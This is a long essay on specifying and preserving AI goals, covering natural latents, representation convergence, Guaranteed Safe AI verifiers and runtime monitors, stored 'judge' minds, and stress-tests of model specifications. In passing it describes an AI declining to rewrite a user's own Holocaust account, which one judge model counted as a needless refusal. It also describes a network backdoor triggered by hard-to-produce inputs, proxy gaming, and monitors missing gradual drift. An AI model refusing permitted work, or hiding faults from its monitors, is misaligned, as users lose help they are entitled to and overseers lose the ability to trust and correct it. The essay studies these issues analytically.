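Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. Measuring either of two well-separated portions of the gas reveals the temperature almost exactly, which satisfies redundancy. Given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one portion provide almost no information about those in the other, which satisfies mediation.

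According to the theorem, if the first learner's variable is natural, it can be computed from any variable of the second learner's that satisfies mediation. The idea of the proof is that any information both parts contain has to pass through the second learner's variable, because nothing else connects the parts. The first learner's variable is such information, because it can be read off either part. Conversely, a concept that is translatable in every case must be readable from each part alone, because the second learner might use X₁ or X₂ itself as the latent variable, and either one trivially satisfies mediation.

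The result also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then repeats the process. The two majorities usually agree. Given the second batch of flips, the average uncertainty about the first majority is 0.058 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits about the first majority.

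This helps the designers of de Blanc's temperature-controlling machine, who could define its goal as the quantity that separate portions of the air have in common, without mentioning atoms. A later theory that made the same predictions about those portions and accounted for the connection between them would contain that quantity in some form.

Many things people value don't satisfy redundancy. Whether Ann consented to her operation may be recorded in one conversation and nowhere else, so nobody could work it out from her scar or from the surgeon's accounts. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a successor model would represent a variable like consent, though the model might still do so.

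### When predictions change a little

The theorem requires both learners to make the same predictions, but a machine usually changes its model because its old predictions were wrong. The 2024 post *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows that even a small difference in predictions can matter a lot.

Two learners can disagree about a channel that carries a million bits. One is almost certain that the channel is broken, so that its output is unrelated to its input, while the other is almost certain that it works perfectly. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion. For the first learner, the natural latent variable is empty because the input and output have nothing in common, while for the second it is the whole million-bit message.

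By a standard measure, the learners' predictions differ by only about 50 bits. Each output bit that matched the input would double the first learner's odds that the channel works, so after 50 matches it would think the channel as likely to work as not. A few more matches would make it nearly certain that the channel works. So 50 or 60 bits of evidence, out of a million, can change the concept from empty to enormous.

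The post describes a less fragile way to construct the variables, though its general guarantee weakens as the number of observed parts grows. Some of this instability may be unavoidable. People change their concepts when a decisive experiment overturns a theory, and a method that never allowed this would keep a machine using the concept of indivisible atoms.

Researchers have made more progress on a related problem, which is whether a variable that meets a looser version of redundancy guarantees that a strict one exists. The looser version requires only that once somebody has seen one part of the world, the other part adds no information about the concept. Variables that meet it are easier to find in data. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* offered a proof that wherever a looser variable exists, a strict one does too, with only a limited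 increase in error, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a fatal flaw in it.

A year later, David Lorell used language models to produce a new proof, which Lean checked. It shows that the strict variable's error is at most 1,771 times the looser one's. Others soon reduced that factor to 96, and experiments suggest that the true figure is around 2. If the looser variable has an error of 0.01 bits, the original bound allows the strict one an error of almost 18 bits, which could make it useless, while the improved bound allows slightly less than one bit.

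### What trained networks have in common

Researchers can test Wentworth's hope directly by training several neural networks separately and comparing the results. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. A network represents each picture or caption as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Researchers can therefore check whether pictures that lie close together in one network have captions that lie close together in another.

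Some of the apparent agreement came from how people measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks score higher on many similarity measures even when their representations are unrelated. Larger networks can use longer lists of numbers, which leave more room for chance resemblance. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best score, so deeper networks have more chances to score high. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions so that they no longer matched, recalculated the scores, and counted only agreement above what shuffling produced.

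This correction removed most of the evidence that the overall arrangement of points was converging. Networks still matched on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

Researchers still dispute whether networks also agree on a larger scale. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that relationships between items converge both locally and globally, while agreement on exact distances is much weaker. Its global measure links all the items into a tree with the shortest possible total length. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that about 88% of the links two networks shared were between nearest neighbours, so this measure mostly repeats the local finding.

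Shi and colleagues also questioned the correction that Gröger and colleagues used. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, similarity rose with model size before the correction (a trend of 0.68) and fell with size after it (−0.85). Shi and colleagues attribute this reversal to correcting the best score over all layers. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its original direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

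Training can make networks less alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On one similarity measure, untrained models scored 0.864 and trained ones 0.612. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, and on hard problems where their reasoning failed. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the networks' shared design, and two models can represent a question in similar ways but reason about it differently.

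*Representing Beauty* (2025) describes more encouraging work by Jha and colleagues, who translated between the representations of different models without any matched examples to learn from. This is close to what a goal would need to survive a change of model. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that two systems could converge on a distinction that no human concept adequately describes, so agreement between machines may not extend to people.

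If a new world model preserves which acts are nearest to each other better than it preserves the distances between them, some ways of writing a goal should survive the change better than others. Suppose designers store a thousand acts, each labelled harmful or harmless. One rule gives a new act the label of the nearest stored act. Another counts an act as harmful if it lies within a distance of 0.2 from any harmful example. The first rule has a fair chance of giving similar verdicts in the new model. The second may not, because a distance of 0.2 might now cover far more acts than before, or almost none. The stored examples give either rule little basis for classifying an act unlike any of them.

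### Scores that arrive without an error message

Some of these failures would be obvious. If Hibbard's matching program finds nothing that fits "John Smith", the machine has no goal to pursue, and an engineer can see which description failed. A mistake in the formula may also be easy to spot. A reader of Arbital's page asked whether one of its numbers should be four, and the author corrected it.

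A utility function that has lost its meaning usually gives no warning. The machine whose world model contains only indivisible atoms still calculates a score for every plan. Its predictions about its camera may remain accurate, because the imaginary computer in its model reproduces the results of real experiments, so testing those predictions would not reveal the fault. The programmers might notice that the machine had stopped making diamonds. They could then trace the fault to a single assumption, that atoms are basic, but in 1900 hardly anyone reading the code would have questioned it.

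The corridor machine also gives no warning with its score of 0.503, but in that case an engineer could check for a mismatch. If the machine starts in the middle square and moves right, it always reaches square 4. Translating that move through the old corridor and back gives square 4 a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715, or about 0.36, and square 5 a probability of almost 0.5. The engineer could have the machine stop and ask for help whenever a translated prediction was this poor.

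Carbon-14 would pass that test. It forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, so an old model that treated it as token 6 would predict its chemistry almost perfectly. Under the mapping, a diamond made of carbon-14 would count fully as a diamond, and nothing would prompt the machine to check whether people wanted diamonds made of carbon-14.

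## Safety specifications that an AI's actions must be proved to meet

An AI can fully meet a requirement to stay within a limit, unlike a goal of making as much diamond as possible, where it could always make more. For example, an AI that must keep a medicine store at or below 15°C has nothing further to achieve once the store is cold enough.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI systems should prove that the systems will stay within limits of this kind. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what could happen after each action the AI might take. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to show that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, either with certainty or with a known probability. The AI can remain a black box, because the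 verifier can check its outputs before they take effect.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone cannot provide this assurance. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### A temperature limit in three parts

Suppose the specification for the medicine store is that, on any given day, the chance of the temperature exceeding 15°C is at most 1%. The world model has three lines, each covering one hour:

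- With the cooling off, the temperature rises by at most 2 degrees.
- With the cooling on, it falls by at least 1 degree.
- The cooling unit breaks down with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000.

The AI proposes to read the thermometer every hour and switch the cooling on whenever the reading is above 12. The verifier can prove that this plan works if the store starts the day at 14 degrees or below. An hour without cooling raises a temperature of 12 or below to 14 at most. An hour of cooling brings a temperature between 12 and 14 to 13 at most. So the store never gets above 14 while the unit is working, and the chance of a breakdown during the day is at most 24 in 10,000, or 0.24%.

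This model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it deliberately allows for more than could really happen. If the store warms by only half a degree an hour, "at most 2 degrees" is still true and the proof still holds. But the verifier also rejects some safe plans. For example, switching on the cooling only once the store is above 14 degrees would be safe in the real store, but in the model the temperature could reach 16.

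The proof covers only the store as modelled. If someone props the door open on a hot day, the temperature might rise by 4 degrees in an hour, and the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that provably meets its specification in the model also meets it in reality, over n steps, with probability of at least:

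(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 1 in 1,000 per hour, the guaranteed success rate is about 97.6% for a day but less than 0.02% for a year.

### The same three parts with harm

A specification might require that the AI cause no harm. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate, because people disagree about borderline cases, but they offer a definition as a starting point. Someone assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses a default utility, the level that counts as normal in the circumstances. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with a utility below the default and some alternative would have led to a better outcome.

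This handles one case better than the toy rule, which forbade emergency surgery on an unconscious patient. Suppose the default is set at 0.9, surviving with a scar at 0.7, and dying without the operation at 0. The surgery leaves the patient below the default, but she would have been worse off without it, so the surgeon did not harm her. However, the verdict depends on which alternatives the model includes. If the modeller adds a keyhole operation that would have left her at 0.8, the same surgery counts as harm.

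Whether an action counts as harm also depends on the default utility against which its outcome is compared. Suppose Bob's utility is 0.7 if someone insults him and 0.8 otherwise. The insult harms him if the default is 0.75 but not if it is 0.65. A verifier can work with either number but can't choose between them, and nobody can measure the right default the way an engineer measures how fast a store warms up. A later generation that takes insults more seriously would want a different number, so the drift that used to affect "Harms" now affects the utilities and the default.

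Developers could use a measurable proxy for harm, such as hospital admissions. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy that tracks harm in normal conditions may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. For example, a system that had to keep admissions low could turn patients away.

### Moving the difficulty

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) objects that with this approach "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because developers still have to convince everyone else that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds also sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between the properties people want, the specification, the program and physical reality. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, would prefer developers to spend the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would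 or would not happen.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes another critic, Andrew Dickson, on the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. He says engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but no proof that the lander would land safely, or even that a defective transistor would not stop the software.

These objections resemble the claim that formalisation only moves drift into the primitive predicates, but they identify other places where a guarantee can fail. The store's model fails when someone opens the door, even though the meanings of "temperature" and "15" haven't changed. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

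### Margins, monitors and expiry dates

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal. It accepts that every guarantee is about a model, but argues that a model can be reliable without being exact. Dickson had doubted that anyone could build a provably safe DNA synthesis machine. The paper replies that researchers could rule out infection by a virus without simulating a whole human body. They would check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, much as the store's verifier rejects some safe plans.

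Hatfield-Dodds thinks proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Part of the disagreement is about which property to prove, since "cannot enter a human cell" is much narrower than "safe for humans". A virus that destroyed wheat would pass the cell test but could still cause a famine. The margin covers uncertainty about whether a virus can enter a cell, but not the possibility that infection was the wrong thing to test for.

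A specification can absorb some drift if it forbids more than people now count as harm. If a charter had forbidden insults from the start, it would not matter that later generations came to see them as harm. But such a margin is harder to widen than a physical one. An engineer can quadruple the estimate of how fast a store warms up and still run the store, but a specification that forbade everything anyone might ever count as harm would forbid both operating on an unconscious patient and leaving her to die.

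Another safeguard is a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model allows. If the store warms by 4 degrees in an hour, the monitor hands control to a simpler backup system, which might run the cooling at full power and call an engineer. The defence suggests the same safeguard for Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, whose designers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. That approximation has no proven error limit, but a monitor could detect when the ball stopped behaving as predicted.

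Developers can also approve a system for a short period, then shut it down or put it into a safe mode unless it passes verification again. In one design, the verifier only has to show that the backup system could still recover control after the next two steps. Short periods limit how long an undetected error can do damage, but a long series of them carries the same total risk as one long period unless somebody corrects the model along the way.

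The last reply is that the proposal makes assumptions explicit. A regulator can read "at most 2 degrees" and ask for the evidence, whereas it is often unclear how written principles affect the behaviour of an AI trained on them. According to the defence, explicit assumptions still do not close the gap between what people intend and what they specify, and the approach does not suit chatbots because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally. Its recommendation is to use the approach in fields with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

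### What a monitor cannot notice

When the model makes a wrong prediction, these safeguards strongly support the claim that failures in formal systems are easy to identify. The open door shows up within an hour, and an engineer can trace the problem to one line of the model. Researchers may extend this to models that an AI learns for itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes models with measurable error, so that an agent can detect and correct departures from its specification.

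A wrong specification is much harder to detect. Suppose the store starts to hold a vaccine that spoils above 8°C. The temperature stays below 15°C, every prediction comes true and the proof remains valid, but the vaccine is ruined. A chemist could discover this by testing a vial, but there is no equivalent test for a wrong definition of harm. If Bob's default utility should have been 0.75 instead of 0.65, the model may still predict exactly what the AI will say to him and how he will react. No observation can contradict the default, because it is not a prediction.

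Bob could complain, but that would not show whether the cause was a mistranslation or later drift. Regular re-approval does not help either if the verifier uses the same specification each time. A system that needed daily approval would pass about 36,500 checks in a century without anyone having to reconsider what "harm" meant.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. The insult to Bob could be one such case, alerting people to the choice between 0.65 and 0.75. The method works only if somebody has proposed a second specification, and people in a later century would judge the case by their own standards. Once a dispute has begun, though, a formal specification has an advantage over prose, because the parties can see exactly which number they disagree about.

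### Young's argument that harm cannot be fully specified

If no specification of harm could ever be complete, looking for a better default would only reduce the problem. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, offers a proof of this from information theory. The entropy H(O) is the average uncertainty about whether a case is truly harmful, measured in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) is how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that the specification never removes all of it:

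I(O; I) < H(O)

The proof sketch starts from the assumption that the truth about harm lies outside the specification and therefore contains information the specification lacks. Since a perfect specification would lack nothing, it follows from this assumption that no specification is perfect.

The step marked by "therefore" does not follow, because a record can contain all the information about something outside it. A notebook can contain the full result of a coin toss, and an engineer can copy a regulator's limit of 15°C exactly. Information theory guarantees only that I(O; I) is no greater than H(O). The two are equal if someone who has read the specification has no uncertainty left about any case, so Young needs a separate reason to think that some uncertainty always remains.

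Young's reason is that "harm" has several meanings, and different people give them different weight. For example, a hospital system told to minimise harm may have to choose between treating five people with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Even perfect predictions of every medical result would not settle whether to minimise the total harm or the worst harm to any one person. The example is persuasive evidence that "harm" is ambiguous, but it doesn't fit the theorem well, because the theorem assumes that each case has one true verdict. If there is no true verdict on which choice is less harmful, the specification can't have left one out.

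Young suggests estimating the entropy H(O) from how much people disagree. In a made-up example, a set of 1,000 triage cases has an entropy of 0.8 bits, of which the system captures 0.4. But entropy can be high even when people agree. If everyone agreed on exactly which quarter of the cases were harmful, the entropy would still be about 0.81 bits, and a specification that listed those cases would capture all of it.

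Young's assumption is easier to defend for a text that has to last for centuries. Drafters cannot record the outcome of moral debates that have not happened yet. If "harm" in their text means whatever people will count as harm in 2400, the text almost certainly leaves some verdicts uncertain. That reason no longer applies if "harm" means what the drafters themselves counted as harm, but readers then have to find out what the drafters thought.

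In a later abstract, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young proposes physical safety limits that work whatever the software does. A simple example is a fuse that cuts the power at a set temperature, but nobody can build a similar device to prevent humiliation.

Verifiers have limits even when everyone agrees on the specification. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that any fixed verifier will fail to certify some safe behaviour once that behaviour is complex enough. Requiring proof would therefore rule out some safe behaviour, whereas a wrong definition of harm can lead a verifier to approve harmful acts.

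### English phrases inside the logic

Some recent specifications leave the difficult words in English. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes rules for AI agents that use formal logic but whose basic predicates can be phrases such as "busy intersection" or "rotten food". A language model either judges directly whether the phrase applies or writes a short program to decide. Dalrymple and colleagues had already placed logic with learned predicates at level 4 of 7 on their scale of specifications, where level 7 encodes everything people might want.

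In the toy rule, Harms(a, x) would become a question to a language model about whether act a harms person x. The rest of the rule would work as before, so if the model classified the insult as harming Bob, and he had not consented, the rule would forbid the insult. But "harms" would now apply to whatever the model classified as harm. Replacing the model with one trained on later text could change the rule's verdicts overnight, as new Home Office guidance did for "good character".

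Barke and Murali describe such predicates as "cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". What counts as a busy intersection differs between rush hour and 2 a.m., and between a city and a small town. They propose recording how predicates relate to one another. For example, a busy intersection should imply yielding before a turn, and rotten food should never count as safe to eat. A monitor could then raise an alarm if the language model judged the same fish to be both rotten and safe to eat.

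This would check meaning, which the store's temperature monitor does not do. But if a model gradually came to accept older fish, it would classify that fish as both fresh and safe, and the check would miss the change. Extra axioms in the village charter have the same limit. Barke and Murali know of no general theory for reasoning with fallible predicates of this kind.

Rules without vague words can also give uncertain verdicts. Suppose an agent may not acquire a file twice without releasing it in between. It acquires a file, then lets a sub-agent acquire it and work on it. One log of these events might record the agent's release before the sub-agent starts, and another might record it after the sub-agent finishes. Only the first log satisfies the rule, although both describe the same events. The verdict depends on how software turns events into a log, even though the meanings of "acquire"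 and "release" haven't changed.

Most of the properties Barke and Murali list are more like Ethereum's ledger entries than like a concept such as harm. For example, an agent must not delete something it does not own or spend more than its budget. In one illustration, the monitor blocks an agent from refunding an order because the return status is "not_shipped" when it should be "received". Anyone reading the log can see what went wrong, if the status matches what happened to the parcel.

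### What developers have proved so far

The largest test of the Guaranteed Safe AI approach in these sources is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in mid-2024 with Dalrymple as director and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that powerful AI could do useful work in the physical world with a "gatekeeper" checking its actions. By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes two of them, one on business processes and the other on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries across Britain's power grid.

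In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he stopped the programme's £18 million plan to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. It later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications, but let the existing projects finish.

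Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely and that the programme would focus first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals include containing AI agents and protecting code on Android devices. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page advertises a £20 million call for more such work. Teams must prove security properties under stated assumptions, and a separate team then attacks the results.

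ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber defence, not to any difficulty in defining harm. But the change moves the programme towards properties that engineers can define in terms of memory, messages and permissions. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

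Developers have proved properties of this kind for real systems. Ammann cites seL4, a verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems including a crewed helicopter. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Formal CHERI* (2022) describes machine-checked proofs of security properties for the design of Morello, a prototype processor that restricts which parts of memory a program can use.

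More recently, Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove several guarantees of the encryption protocol behind the messaging app Signal. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the project took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities in the parts it checked. When the researchers ran the system on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass verification. This is good evidence that failures to meet a formal specification can be easy to identify when the specification concerns keys and messages. The proofs do not cover the rest of the app, or a recipient who shows a private message to someone who will use it to hurt the sender.

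## Keeping an interpreter instead of a definition

Many of these encodings still need someone to judge whether an act is harmful or an applicant is of good character, and anyone doing so in four hundred years will have learned those words in a different society. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, propose that an institution also preserve a digital mind that knows what the founders meant, and restart it from its saved state whenever a hard case arises.

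The mind could be an emulation of a founder's brain, meaning a computer simulation detailed enough to think as she did, or an AI that had spent a long time asking the founders about unusual cases and kept extensive records about them. Finnveden and colleagues compare this with the Bible, whose authors did not record enough of their views for modern readers to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology creates. A stored mind could answer questions that its founders never wrote about. The proposal assumes AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and it addresses what would be feasible, not what anyone should build.

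### Keeping every bit

The simplest form of error correction is to keep several copies of the data and go with the majority where they differ. Suppose each copy of a bit (a 0 or a 1) has a 1% chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. The chance that a majority of the copies flip that year is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. Correcting the minority copies every year keeps the flips from building up. Better codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage. Computers can also protect a calculation by running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result.

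These figures are for independent errors, but a meteor that hits a computer damages all its bits at once. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places and replace any it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy them all.

Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid but warn that error correction does not protect against changes that come from processing data correctly. It would not have saved The DAO, for example, because every node ran the fund's code correctly. A judge has to learn about the world to apply its values, and learning might change them. Humans seem to hold their values as a mixture of intuitions and habits of thought rather than as a separate list, and the same may be true of an AI. Its goals also depend on other concepts, so an ontological crisis could affect them.

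Starting a fresh copy of the judge for each case removes part of this risk. The copy learns only what it needs for that case, whereas a judge that had worked for a century could have changed throughout that time. But the copy may still have to learn a lot if the world has changed.

### Three signs of drift

If a judge learns about a new world and gives a surprising verdict, it may have drifted, or it may have responded sensibly to new facts. Finnveden and colleagues think the difference depends on the goal, but they describe three signs of drift:

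- The founders stated a value so clearly that any sensible listener would see that the judge now contradicts it.
- A copy that knows less about the case hears a short, accurate summary of the judge's reasoning and is confident that the judge has abandoned a rule it never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on something that the judges themselves consider irrelevant, such as the order in which they heard the arguments.

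Each sign suggests a safeguard. Less-informed copies could supervise better-informed ones and question them about their reasoning. Meanwhile, other AIs could search for accurate summaries that would lead a less-informed copy to object. For important decisions, the institution could start many copies and give each a different summary, with the evidence reordered. The copies could then compare their conclusions and advise on what to tell further copies.

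Suppose a hundred copies of the judge consider whether the insult to Bob harmed him. Half hear first that he lost sleep for a month, and half hear first that he laughed at the time. If 48 copies in one group find harm and only 5 in the other do, the order of the evidence matters too much. If all hundred find harm, the test has detected no problem, but the judge may still have drifted. Majority voting removes random errors, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that all the copies make. One misleading fact could affect them all in the same way because they have the same weaknesses, just as the platinum cylinders had the same alloy.

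Asking a less-informed copy can cause the opposite problem, a false alarm. A fresh copy of a judge stored before ventilators existed would probably call it murder if told that surgeons had removed a patient's heart while it was still beating. A copy that has learned about brain death and transplants might approve. The disagreement alone doesn't show whether learning corrected the judge or corrupted it.

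If the copies could not resolve a disagreement, a cautious institution could choose an option that was not ideal but definitely not catastrophic, and use simple AIs to keep the troublesome argument from reaching its judges again. It could even stop philosophical and technological progress so that no new kind of case arose. This would be like freezing Ethereum's virtual machine, but for a whole civilisation, which might then be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

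Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would refuse to do philosophy. They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, though they admit they cannot identify and exclude every source of drift. They also note that repeatedly resetting and testing a human mind would be seriously unethical, and that AI minds may matter morally too.

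### A formal encoding that nobody can read

A stored judge sounds like an alternative to a formal encoding, but if it is a frozen neural network, it is one. A network converts its input into numbers, performs a long calculation on them using parameters fixed during training, and converts the result into an output. If x is the text of a case and θ stands for all the parameters, then:

verdict = f(x, θ)

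θ stays the same once training has stopped, so the same x always gives the same verdict, as long as the software makes no random choices and the computer does its arithmetic in the same way. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The institution would therefore have to store the details of the arithmetic too. An emulated brain would also be a program with exact rules.

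An inspector can examine the toy rule's five predicates one at a time, but a large network has billions of parameters, and no single one defines harm. Testing helps, but nobody can test every input. Finnveden and colleagues mention inputs that are hard to produce but easy to recognise, such as the factors of a very large number. If a network behaved badly only when its input contained those factors, inspectors who could not factorise the number would never trigger the fault. They suggest supervising the network closely whenever such an input appears, and using tools that reveal its internal calculations. They think an institution willing to pay for it could probably build highly transparent AI eventually. Until someone does, a fault in a stored judge will be much harder to trace than one caused by a contract running out of gas.

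### What the judge has to be told

If the function is fixed, its verdicts can change only when its input changes. Any drift must therefore come from the briefing, the account of the case that people or machines in a later century prepare for the judge.

Suppose the framers of the US Constitution had stored a judge that knew exactly what they meant by "domestic violence". A governor today reports that domestic violence, meaning abuse in the home, has risen by a fifth and asks for federal help. The judge would take this to mean an armed uprising and might send troops. It would have kept the original meaning, and the mistake would be the clerk's for passing on the modern phrase. But a judge, unlike a formula, can ask who the rebels are, which would probably clear up the misunderstanding.

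The insult to Bob is harder to explain to a judge from four centuries earlier. A clerk could write that a neighbour called Bob a fool, or that doctors diagnosed an injury caused by the neighbour's words. Both might be true in the language of the clerk's time. The second account includes the later generation's view that hurt feelings are injuries, and a judge that trusts doctors may accept that view. But leaving out the diagnosis could hide something the founders would have cared about, such as a discovery that insults shorten lives. The clerk therefore has to separate new facts from new values, which is much of what the institution wanted the judge to do.

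Letting some copies of the judge decide what to tell others should help, because a copy could ask what the doctors mean by "injury" and request a plainer description. The copy would still depend on people of that time for the answer, but this improves on the nationality program, which had to ask an official whether an applicant was of good character. People can usually check whether Bob lost sleep more easily than whether someone harmed him.

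### Christiano's hypothetical person

Eleven years before *AGI and Lock-in*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, described a way to consult a person without ever running her mind. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a procedure that identifies the right values, instead of stating the values directly. Christiano's version defines utility in three steps:

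1. Find a mathematical model, H, of a particular person's brain that explains a set of brain scans.
2. Describe an ideal computer with unlimited power, T, that H can use.
3. Let H use T for as long as necessary and then output a number. That number is the utility, which the AI tries to make as high as possible.

The hypothetical person could use the computer to simulate the AI and its surroundings, so the number can depend on what the AI does. Nobody has to run the calculation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares this definition to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is exact even though n is very hard to compute. The AI only has to reason about the result, just as people don't need to simulate a thoughtful person's brain to conclude that she would object to torture.

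Once the scans are part of the definition, it contains no predicate such as "harm" for later generations to reinterpret. Christiano believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences, though he did not consider it an adequate way to control AI. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, he added that nobody would want to run an AI with these values, but that the precision makes it easier to raise objections.

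Readers of that post raised several problems. The person's values might change while she was thinking. Christiano suggested that anyone who found herself with an infinitely powerful computer would realise she was hypothetical, which might alter her view of whether hypothetical people matter. One reader thought she might use the computer for pleasure and postpone the problem indefinitely. Choosing the brain model also involves ethical decisions. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* asks whether H should feel hunger, which makes people less charitable but may also help them sympathise with others who suffer.

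Another reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* showed that a definition can be exact and still useless. Suppose the designers replace the scans with a cryptographic hash, a short code that is easy to calculate from the scans but practically impossible to reverse. They add an instruction to search for the scans that produce this code. The definition still identifies the same person and the same utility. But an AI that cannot recover the scans learns nothing about her from the definition, so it cannot use the definition to work out that she would object to torture. An AI with limited computing power might find the scans themselves almost as hard to use.

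A reader pointed out that the brain model could also become outdated as humans changed. Christiano replied that H could simulate the kinds of minds that humans turned into. The reader answered that the AI would mostly reason about those simulations without running them, so the definition would still become less useful. Christiano later preferred to base utility on the views of people living in the real world, each of whom chooses a slightly wiser person to defer to. One reason was that such people should be easier for an AI to predict than someone alone with an infinite computer.

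*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* describes a related proposal called QACI, which points the AI's goal at stored data causally connected to a human instead of defining what people value in terms of physics. The post argues that this avoids the hardest part of the diamond problem, which is defining a diamond in a way that still works under a new ontology. If the human really wanted diamonds, the AI would make diamonds. However, this also gives that human the power to decide what the AI pursues.

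### Three judges reading one specification

No AI judge has been in use for a century, but AI models already interpret written principles meant to govern other models. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested how far the interpreting models agree. They drew pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph guaranteeing, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs.

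Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another AI rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of over 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

Those models do not all follow the same text, so a second test is more relevant to drift. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its AI, and asked whether each of 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%.

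| Pair of judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Judges that flagged responses at random, at the same average rate, would agree about 52% of the time. The three judges scored 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Many of the disagreements came from different readings of the same words. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the AI supplied one. o3 judged that this complied with the Model Spec because the curriculum contained no false statements, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out two well-established theories broke the factual accuracy requirement. Another user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the AI declined.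 Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted this as polite pushback in the user's interest, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that the AI should have helped, because the rules allow users to have their own material rewritten. Claude was more lenient than o3 in another case, accepting an answer about loans that o3 rejected for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

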